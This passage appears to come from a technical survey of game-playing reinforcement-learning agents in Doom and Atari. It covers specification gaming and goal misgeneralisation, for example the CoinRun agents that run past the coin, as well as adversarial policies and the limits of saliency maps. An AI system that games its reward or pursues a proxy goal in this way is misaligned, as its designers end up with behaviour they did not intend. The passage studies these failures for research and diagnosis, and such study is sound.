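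Neither comparison is precise, because Lample and Chaplot don't report how experienced their players were and the organisers give no scores for their colleague's matches. The safest reading is that Arnold was better than a casual player on a familiar map, while the best bots a year later were still worse than an expert. Wu and Tian's account of a match between F1 and a person is consistent with this, since the bot led only briefly.

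### Pixel agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents can play far longer and more varied games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes a model that plays from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a first-person game with a lot of shooting, in 23.7 hours, and also completed the game's expansion, which was not in its training. The average player takes about 27.3 hours, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The faster time doesn't show better shooting, because a person may stop to explore, but finishing the story does require winning its compulsory fights. Zou finds that basic control is no longer the main limit, and that most recurring failures involve memory and learning from events during play.

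Models can now also play shooters they were not trained on. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that a general game-playing model transferred its skills to four unfamiliar ViZDoom maps. In most of the study's browser-based 3D games, it came close to or exceeded the best scores of people new to those games. Ouyang and colleagues' larger model also did better than earlier models on unfamiliar ViZDoom maps, but the opponents there were monsters.

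General chatbots without such training can play much worse. In *I Let ChatGPT Play Crysis*, Fiksdahl (2026) connected ChatGPT to a 3D shooter, and the chatbot got one kill before dying. This was a single informal trial, and the result may be due as much to the connection as to the model.

In December 2026, Borja reported in *AI trained on thousands of Counter-Strike 2 matches defeats Elite game bots* that Syte-80M, a small model trained on professional matches, beat the hardest built-in bots in Counter-Strike 2. The model had realistic reaction times and used only information that a human player could see. The limit on information rules out seeing through walls, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model works from the screen image.

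These results show that the best pixel agents have far greater range and endurance than the Doom bots of 2017. They are weaker evidence of competitive skill, because the opponents were monsters, scripted characters or built-in bots, and the human scores came mostly from beginners. The Quake III tournament is still better evidence that a pixel agent can beat experienced players. Learning from rewards alone also remains difficult, as Tao and Konidaris showed in 2026 when they tested recurrent agents on a small maze. Lumine 2 instead started from an existing model of images and language and learned from thousands of hours of play.

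## What the agents learned, compared with what was rewarded

A trained agent can behave in ways its designer did not intend for three main reasons. In specification gaming, the agent scores well on the reward as written, but the designer wrote the wrong reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be right and the agent earns it in training, but in new situations the agent competently pursues something else that coincided with the reward during training. In cases of incompetence, the agent has not learned to do the task in that situation.

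### Telling the three apart

Two observations separate most cases: how well the agent scores on its own training reward, and whether it still acts skilfully.

| | Score on the reward as written | Skilful behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification gaming | high | yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | high in training, low in the new situation | yes |
| Incompetence | low | no |

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the score to separate the first two. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set stricter conditions for the second. The agent must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, while visibly keeping its abilities. Its new behaviour must be close to the best possible for some non-trivial task. The agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally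 take to mean that it could do the task well after a little extra training.

Watching an agent is often not enough to tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation, because both can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a Doom agent keeps collecting ammunition and neglects its enemies. If its reward for ammunition is too large, this is specification gaming. If it was rewarded only for kills, but ammunition was so scarce in training that collecting more nearly always led to more kills, this is goal misgeneralisation.

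Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that hoarded keys in a maze game. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

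Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game with apples, monsters and shields. Their agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields protected it but earned no points. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not do this, because they had met situations without monsters.

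The same agent can fail either through incompetence or by skilfully doing the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a 3D game that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by doing nothing.

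### Sorting the Doom cases

The records of the Doom bots describe a lot of odd behaviour, but they rarely also show how the bots scored on their own training rewards. The competition results give frags instead of those scores.

Several agents waited in one spot for enemies to come to them. Lample and Chaplot saw this when they trained a single network for the whole deathmatch, and they added Arnold's separate exploring network partly to prevent it. Their results suggest that waiting was sometimes effective. In 15 minutes on the small competition map, the fighting network alone scored 152 frags (167 kills minus 15 suicides), compared with 128 (138 minus 10) when the exploring network was added. On three unfamiliar maps, adding the exploring network raised the average from 31.7 frags to 41.7. An agent may well earn more by waiting where opponents are plentiful, which would make this either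 specification gaming or a legitimate tactic that the designers disliked. Lample and Chaplot don't report how much the fighting network stood still in these tests, so it is uncertain whether waiting explains its higher score on the small map.

Wu and Tian trained an early version of F1 only in the square arena, and on the competition map it too stayed in one place and ambushed passing opponents. It must have done so for a different reason. F1's reward penalised standing still so heavily that the bot would have lost about 40 points in a motionless two-minute match, far more than it could gain from its few kills, so this was not specification gaming. The bot still shot well, and Wu and Tian say that such a model adapted quickly to harder maps, so it passes Shah and colleagues' provisional test of capability. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore plausible, because shooting whatever comes into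 view is nearly the whole task in an open arena. But nobody measured whether the bot was close to the best possible at that or any other task.

Hafner's agents learned to walk backward into a wall at an angle and slide along it until they reached a side room with weapons. Hafner never saw them reach the rooms with health items this way, and suggests the reason may be that dying carried no penalty. This is reasonable, since an agent that rarely makes kills loses little by dying. But the agents may have learned a route without learning to seek weapons, since they couldn't see the room behind them as they moved backward. Swapping the contents of the rooms would help test this, because agents that had learned a route would still slide to the same rooms. Retraining with a penalty for death would test Hafner's explanation.

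F1 seldom collected ammunition, even when it had run out. Wu and Tian note that this did little harm in a deathmatch, where dying refilled the bot's ammunition. But F1's reward function penalised death and rewarded pickups, so the bot was missing out on reward, which looks more like incompetence than specification gaming. F1 saw only four recent images, so it could not have known where it had last passed a box of ammunition. Poor memory could be ruled out as the explanation if F1 had no ammunition and still walked past a box in plain view.

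The clearest case of incompetence is Ivomi, the bot that finished last on the first track in 2016 with 149 kills and 727 suicides. Under the rules, the weakest bot played eight ten-minute matches, so it killed itself about nine times a minute. On the second track, where bots started with pistols instead of rocket launchers, it had only 15 suicides but also only 13 kills. Wydmuch and colleagues attribute the bots' suicides in general to poor aim and a failure to understand their surroundings. A reward that ignored suicides might have led Ivomi to kill itself more often, but it would not explain why the bot made so few kills. This record would count as a success only under a very strange reward, such as one for firing.

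The bots that fired at certain wall textures are harder to classify. Their behaviour varied greatly between maps. In 2017, another player was in view for only 8% of the shots that a bot called Turmio fired on one unfamiliar map, but for 76% on another. Perhaps these bots mistook the walls for enemies, which would be a failure of recognition. Or perhaps they had learned to fire at some pattern that had accompanied enemies in training, which would be closer to goal misgeneralisation. The organisers did not report which textures the bots had trained on, so there is no way to tell. Turmio also used a separate program to detect enemies, and the fault may have been there.

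Forgetting enemies that had left the screen is probably incompetence too. F1 could not avoid this, but bots with recurrent networks could in principle have remembered. But the maps in 2017 were small and crowded, so ignoring one opponent and waiting for the next may not have lowered a bot's score much. A match against a single opponent would show whether such a bot can chase an enemy when it has no other way to score.

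### Why the reward does not settle the goal

Goal misgeneralisation is possible even with a perfect reward, and the argument for this has four steps:

1. Rewards can change the network only through situations that the agent meets in training.
2. Two policies that act identically in all those situations earn identical rewards there.
3. In most training environments, something else reliably accompanies whatever the designer cares about. There are then at least two policies that act alike in training but differently elsewhere.
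4. The rewards therefore can't decide between these policies, so other features of the training must.

If every enemy in a version of Doom wore green during training, and nothing else in the game were green, one policy could track enemies while another could track green patches.

| Situation | Enemy-tracking policy | Green-tracking policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training: green enemy on the left | turns left and fires | turns left and fires |
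| Training: no enemy, nothing green | explores | explores |
| New: green banner on the left | explores | turns left and fires |
| New: brown enemy on the left | turns left and fires | explores |

In training, both policies fire the same shots and make the same kills. An actor-critic method would calculate the same advantages for both, and a person watching a million matches would see no difference. Yet on a new map with brown enemies and green banners, the second policy would waste its ammunition on the banners while the enemies shot it.

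The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third depends on the environment, and a designer can weaken it, as DeepMind did by changing the colours of its laser tag bots at random. This removes colour as a cue but leaves others, such as the way the bots move. It follows only that we can't tell from a high training score which policy the agent has learned, not that it will learn the wrong one. Which policy it learns then depends on things like the network's design, its random starting weights and the order of its training tasks.

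A few brown enemies in training may not be enough to correct the mistake, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Scale the return so that it always lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which following the cue differs from pursuing the true goal. Compared with the best policy, a policy that follows only the cue loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds the exact best policy, so let ε be the largest average loss at which it may stop. If α ≤ ε, training can end with the policy that follows only the cue. For instance, if 1% of matches have brown enemies, the green-tracking policy loses at most 0.01 on average, and training that stops within 0.02 of the best return could produce it. The theorem shows that this can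 happen, but not how often it does.

### The CoinRun experiments

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can handle new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

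Langosco and colleagues trained agents from pixels on a wide variety of computer-generated levels. During training, a coin worth 10 points was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Until then, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour. The reward was correct throughout and the agents kept their skills, so this is neither specification gaming nor incompetence. Langosco and colleagues also present a case of lost ability, in which the agent's skills broke down when the image's contrast changed.

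A success rate alone would have hidden much of this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a trivial program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The agent's lead of less than four percentage points may come entirely from avoiding monsters and obstacles, so its success rate is weak evidence that it was trying to get the coin. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

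The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. The critic's value estimates, however, were highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to these estimates across 950 images. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so even an accurate reading of an agent's value estimates may not reveal what the agent pursues.

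Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it further. Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no new rewards. A proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI used unrewarded images from 50 of the new levels to produce two candidates for the true reward, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A person picked the first, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is a clear improvement, but the method works only if the right reward is among the candidates.

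### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how rare the exceptions can be before ordinary training fails, using three maze games in which the agent received a simple grid of symbols instead of a picture. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless it was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. A version of the keys and chests game also needed about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The threshold in CoinRun was 2%, so there appears to be no single safe proportion.

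They also tested training methods based on regret, which is the gap between the agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it soon meets many such levels. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. The most advanced version, which was given the exact best return for each level, worked in all three games even when only one original level in 100,000 was unusual, the lowest nonzero share tested. In the keys and chests game, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return. All these methods also depend on the reward being correct in the unusual levels. In the Doom example, they could help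 only if the game could produce a brown enemy or a green banner.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents from pixels to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. Shape generally had more influence than colour, but some shapes and colours had far more than others. Langosco and colleagues' result came from a single pair of objects, so it can't support a general rule about colour.

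The order of training also affected what agents learned. They often continued to favour features of their first target after training on a second, and a feature shared by both targets could keep them from learning the second target's other feature. This is a reason for caution about curricula like F1's, since a habit from an easy first stage might survive the later ones. However, the F1 bot, which waited in ambush when trained only in the arena, was always on the move after further training on the competition map.

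Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history. Their method simulates how a few numbers, which represent how strongly different features influence the agent, would change during training. It worked even for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it, though only in small mazes whose colours and shapes they had chosen. In Doom, nobody has a complete list of the visual features an agent might have learned.

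### Habits or goals

Some people would object that these agents have no goals. A policy turns images into button presses, and the CoinRun agent may have learned only to press right and to jump when something is in the way. On this view, it is misleading to say that the agent pursues the wrong goal, because it just has a habit that no longer suits the situation.

Shah and colleagues reply that their definition requires only that the agent's behaviour amounts to doing some task well, not that the agent has a desire or any internal representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it was heading for some goal, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. They calculated how likely each explanation made the observed movements in a small grid world. The goal explanation had a probability of 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to the place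 where the target used to be, and 7% for a path that followed memorised moves and then became random. The researchers constructed these paths, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it could not establish whether a Doom bot was pursuing a goal.

Brown and Young's results give the reply some further support. For each agent, they gave every object a score and used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in pairs left out of the calculation. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. A loose collection of habits would not necessarily produce such a consistent ranking, although a single habit of approaching the most eye-catching shape might.

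The two descriptions predict different behavior. An agent with a goal should find another way when its usual route is blocked. The maze agents had to take different turns in every new maze, so "it goes to the top right corner" predicts their movements better than any list of button presses. "Habit" is probably the better word for Hafner's wall-sliding agents, since their trick depended on the layout of one hall. The CoinRun agents fall somewhere in between. The practical problem is much the same either way, because a bot that fires at green banners wastes as much ammunition from habit as it would in pursuit of a goal.

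### Opponents that behave strangely

A match tests an agent only against the way its opponents play. The other bots were unprepared for Arnold's hard-coded crouching, and Wydmuch and colleagues concluded that people could easily exploit the bots' weaknesses.

Researchers look for such weaknesses systematically by training adversarial policies, which learn to beat a particular agent whose weights stay fixed. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never learned to stand up properly. It fell to the ground in odd positions, and the runner, which could deal with normal blockers, usually fell over too. The runner did much better against this opponent when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it.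 The blocker was therefore winning mainly by affecting what the runner observed, and hardly at all by getting in its way.

Very strong agents have the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program playing at a superhuman level. The adversary won by reaching a kind of position that KataGo misjudged badly, although it did not play Go well in general. People could learn to do the same. The results show that neither self-play nor an excellent match record rules out such an attack. Neither victim played from a screen image, so the results don't show how easily a similar attack would beat a particular Doom bot.

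More matches of the same kind would not solve this. If an agent plays 300 matches without a certain failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that the failure occurs in fewer than 1% of matches, but only against opponents like those already tested. Training an adversary is a stronger test than a tournament because it searches for the rare opponent behaviour that such a sample leaves out, though a failed search doesn't prove that the agent has no weakness.

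Matches have the same limitation as a test of what the agent has learned. In the Doom example, a tester could not tell the two policies apart by running more matches against green enemies. Showing the agent a single green banner could reveal the difference, but the tester would first have to suspect that colour mattered.

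## Explaining a decision by the pixels behind it

A saliency map shows which parts of the game image most affect the network's output, usually as a heat map laid over the image. It can suggest which cues, such as colour, are worth testing in an agent. If the bright areas covered only an enemy's green armour, colour would be an obvious cue to test.

### Two ways to make a saliency map

One method uses the gradient. Take one output of the network, f, such as the raw score for "attack", and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The saliency of that pixel is the size of the derivative:

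Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, its saliency is 2. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels, so making a saliency map takes little compute. However, the map describes only the effects of tiny changes, so an enemy may be the whole reason for a shot and still have a low gradient if no slight change in brightness would make it harder to recognise.

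The other method changes a whole patch of the image and measures what happens. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps generally poor and blurred the image locally instead:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here I is the image, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is highest at the centre of the patch and fades out over several pixels. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The saliency of the patch is then

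S = ½ Σₐ (zₐ(I) − zₐ(I′))²

where zₐ is the raw score for action a, before the network converts scores to probabilities. For the critic, the formula is ½(V(I) − V(I′))². With an image of 80 by 80 pixels and a patch every five pixels, a map requires 256 blurred images and 257 runs of the network.

### An enemy, a medikit and a health display

In this made-up example, a Doom agent with 20% health sees an enemy straight ahead and a medikit to the left. The program blurs one thing at a time.

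| Blurred patch | Attack | Turn left | Move forward | Policy saliency | Value estimate | Value saliency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | | 0.20 | |
| Enemy | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Medikit | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Health display | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Bare wall | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0 |

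The policy map is brightest on the enemy and the value map on the health display, so it matters which one a researcher publishes. Neither map shows the direction of a change, because the formula squares the change. The enemy would be just as bright if blurring it had made the agent more likely to attack. The maps also don't show whether the network reads the health figure correctly. To check that, a tester would have to replace the 20 with 100 and see whether the agent still turned towards the medikit.

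A bright patch may not affect the choice. If blurring part of the image raised all three action scores by 1, its saliency would be ½ × 3 = 1.5, the highest in the table. But the action probabilities would not change, because they depend only on the differences between the scores.

Q-learning agents such as Arnold have a similar problem, because each output combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) measured the two parts separately. They started with a completely covered image and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, most salient first, to see how quickly the network's output recovered. How well a saliency method did depended considerably on which part they measured.

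### Agents with a known flaw

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from a test in which the researchers knew in advance what the maps should show. Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert's moves in three Atari games. For some networks, a few extra pixels at the top of the image gave away the expert's next move, while for the others those pixels were random. Both kinds played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. In all three games, the blur maps showed high saliency on the extra pixels only when those pixels gave away the move.

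The maps also helped with agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, some partly trained agents had high saliency along the corridors and almost none on the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then checked the reward and noticed that there was no penalty for being caught. As with Hafner's Doom agent, retraining with a penalty would show whether its absence was the cause.

### Attention built into the network

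A designer can also build the saliency map into the agent. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) adds a module after the network's convolutional layers. The module computes a weight for each position in the feature maps and multiplies the features there by that weight. Features with a weight near zero hardly reach the later layers, so the weights serve as a saliency map. The network learns these weights from the ordinary game reward.

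Nikulin and colleagues tried a sharp version and a coarse one, in which each weight covers a 36-by-36-pixel square of the 84-by-84-pixel image. The table gives average scores for five agents of each kind.

| Game | No attention | Coarse attention | Sharp attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
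| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

Coarse attention lowered scores little or not at all, though its high average in Space Invaders is weak evidence of an improvement because scores there varied enormously. The sharp version did worse than the ordinary network in five of the six games. To fit it into memory, the researchers had to add up the features from all positions, which discards information about where things are. The coarse version also scored lower in every game when its features were added up this way.

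Nikulin and colleagues then compared the maps with recordings of where people looked while playing. They conclude that all the models beat chance and none was clearly best. But on one of their three measures, the sharp version scored slightly below chance in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Even a good match would not prove much, since an agent may play well using pixels that people ignore.

Attention can still suggest hypotheses to test. The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) selects a few patches of the image, and was tested on a Doom task where the player must dodge fireballs. It selected the fireballs, but also parts of the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait of the player's face. In Doom this face gets bloodier as health falls, so the agent may have used it as a health display, or may have selected it only because it had strong contrast.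 Freezing the face on one expression would help distinguish between these explanations.

### F1's filters and extreme frames

Wu and Tian used two simpler checks on F1. The first was to draw the first-layer filters as small pictures, which is possible because their weights connect directly to pixels. This showed that the current frame's filters were the cleanest. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern across many games. Networks trained by gradient methods had smaller weights on older frames, but networks produced by evolutionary algorithms did not show this pattern. Some filters resembled edge detectors, though they were less crisp than those in networks trained on photographs.

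A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels, so it can't represent "enemy". For deeper layers, Such and colleagues provide software for finding the image patches that activate a given unit most strongly. In an agent for Seaquest, a submarine game, one unit's top patches all contained submarines. The same search could find an enemy detector in a Doom agent, but the top patches don't show what else activates the unit slightly less strongly.

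The second check was to look at frames with extreme value estimates in ten matches, which gave the estimates of 0.97 just before a hit and −0.44 without ammunition. Both are reasonable, as Wu and Tian say, but they come from two frames out of more than 10,000. They also come from the critic, which can depend on something different from what guides the actor, as it did in the CoinRun agents.

Because F1 receives its ammunition count as a separate number, a saliency map of the low-value frame could highlight the enemy but would not show that the rocket launcher was empty. Changing that number from 0 to 10 while keeping the image the same would show how much the lack of ammunition lowered the estimate.

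### Changing the game to test an explanation

Researchers seldom make such checks. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Of these, 40 were explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

They then tested three explanations in versions of Atari games whose state they could edit, so every test image was one the game could draw. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side. The map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers mirrored the wall, the bright area did not move with the tunnel to the other side, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

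In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. When the researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero or replaced it with random numbers, the agent's play suffered to different degrees, but the score's saliency stayed much the same. The saliency maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, but not how it affected the agent's play.

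In the third test, the researchers checked their impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. This seems right, although the Breakout result does not show that the map was inaccurate. The network may have responded to a gap in that one place. The mistake was to infer from some bright pixels that it had learned the general idea of a tunnel.

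### Maps of networks with random weights

A more basic fault of some saliency maps is that they depend very little on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change. Plain gradient maps did, but those made by Guided Backprop, which discards negative values during the backward pass, barely changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. In Doom, such a method might outline an enemy even for an untrained agent.

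Huber and colleagues repeated the test with Atari agents and found that the blur method depended only weakly on the weights of the output layer, probably because its formula adds up the changes in all the actions' scores. If a patch strongly affects the last hidden layer, even random output weights will turn that into a large change in some score. Huber and colleagues propose a modified version that fixes the problem.

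Defenders of saliency maps reply that the test can mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps of a trained and a random network may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. When each image contained a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the right answer, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both picked out the correct object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the network's weights were randomized.

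The reply makes one failed test a weaker reason to dismiss a method. It doesn't resolve the objection from Atrey and colleagues, because a map can depend on the right weights and still lead people to the wrong explanation.

### Whether maps help people

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the giveaway pixels. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 35.5% of the students chose correctly after watching ordinary videos, and 58.1% did after watching the same videos with saliency maps. No group watched the ordinary videos twice, so some of the gain may have come from watching a second time.

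A harder test gave much worse results. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for dying quickly. They showed 100 people an explanation of an agent's decision and asked which of the four goals that agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

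| Explanation | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With 400 answers for each kind of explanation, 22.5% is no different from guessing. Yet people were confident or very confident in 188 of their answers about saliency maps, and only 24% of those were right. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair because saliency maps explain the next action rather than a long-term goal. But people do use them to judge goals, and Towers and colleagues show that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

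The two results are compatible. A map that highlights pixels that should be irrelevant is easy to interpret. A highlighted ghost is harder to interpret, because an agent that hunts ghosts and one that flees from them both need to know where the ghosts are. Similarly, a Doom agent rewarded only for kills and one penalised only for deaths could have nearly identical maps, with the enemy highlighted in both.

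Splitting the expected return by source of reward may help more with this question. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a user study in which people understood an agent better when they saw these separate estimates than when they saw object saliency maps, although the extra detail may have overloaded some of them. For F1, such an explanation could show how much of the estimated return came from expected kills and how much from ammunition.

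### Attention profiles

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to answer these criticisms with measurements. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average over a fixed set of 50 images, rather than interpreting individual maps. They repeat this throughout training, so any change in the result must come from changes in the network's weights. They also repeat their main results with other saliency methods and test them against the agent's behaviour.

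In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained by two forms of Q-learning, and about 20% in agents trained by two actor-critic methods. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-learning agents lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display had little effect on any of the agents. In this case, the saliency figures indicated a weakness that was not visible in the ordinary scores, and the experiment confirmed it.

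In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, some of the agents' saliency still fell on that ball, and in a separate test they sometimes chased it. Beylier and colleagues could therefore detect wasted effort that the reward was not designed to produce. The method requires a person or program to label the objects beforehand, so it would miss a cue that nobody thought to label.

### What changes in a shooter

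Most of these results come from games with a fixed camera, such as Breakout. In Doom, every turn moves the whole image. If the image is 80 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, a 10-degree turn shifts an enemy by about nine pixels. Blurring the same patch in all of an agent's stacked frames would hide the enemy in one frame and miss it in the next. Blurring only the latest frame would leave the enemy visible in the older ones, and the frame-order test showed that older frames can affect F1's choices.

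An enemy's size on screen can also distort the result. A patch a few pixels wide can remove a distant enemy completely, but only part of one that fills a third of the screen, and the network may still recognise the rest. The nearby enemy could then look less important merely because it is larger. ViZDoom's object labels would let a program blur whole enemies instead and follow them from frame to frame. The labels would also allow attention profiles to be calculated, but Beylier and colleagues require images in which every chosen object is present and none overlap, which would be hard to collect in a crowded deathmatch.

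A decision may also depend on something that has left the screen. In *DRLViz*, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) studied a ViZDoom agent with a recurrent network that had to collect four items in a fixed order, ending with a blue sphere. In one episode, the sphere came into view before the agent had collected the other three items, and the saliency map stayed dark there. When the agent encountered the sphere again after collecting them, the map lit up. An expert concluded that the agent had deliberately ignored the sphere the first time, though it may have been harder to recognise in that view. If the expert was right, the difference came from the agent's memory, which a saliency map of the current image cannot show.

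Blurring parts of the blank wall at the T-junction can't remove the opponent from an agent's memory. A program could instead blur the earlier images, one patch at a time, and rerun the network from each blurred image onward. Covering ten seconds at seven decisions a second, with 256 patches per image, would take about 640,000 runs of the network to explain one turn. Blurring only the labelled opponents would take far fewer runs, but would miss anything else that influenced the decision.

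## Reading the network's internal activity and memory

A saliency map of the current image doesn't show what the agent has stored in memory. A researcher can pause the game and print every weight and activation (the number a unit outputs for a given input) in the network, including the activations that hold the memory, but even a complete printout doesn't explain the policy.

### Why the numbers are hard to read

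A printout of an agent's activations might show that unit 37 of its memory is at 0.8, but nobody assigned that unit a meaning. Its position is also arbitrary, because swapping units 37 and 90 along with all their connections would not change how the agent plays. Training the same design again may therefore put the same information somewhere else. Arnold's enemy detector is an exception, because its designers trained one output to match a known fact.

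A fact can also be spread over several units. In this made-up example, two units together record whether an enemy is in view and whether the rocket launcher is empty:

| Situation | Unit A | Unit B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Enemy in view | 1 | 1 |
| Launcher empty | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

A value of 1 on unit A could mean an enemy or an empty launcher, and a value of 0 on unit B could mean both or neither. The network loses no information, since the next layer can recover "enemy in view" as half the sum of the two units, but someone who studies one unit at a time will miss that signal. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes similar mixing in a real agent, trained on the platform game CoinRun. One of the agent's features responded strongly to coins, but also to a small square in the corner of the screen that shows the agent's speed.

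Memory also makes the network's activity harder to interpret, because an activation may depend on an image from many steps earlier. The Doom agent that Jaunet and colleagues studied has a memory of 128 numbers and plays for up to 525 steps, so one episode can produce 67,200 memory values.

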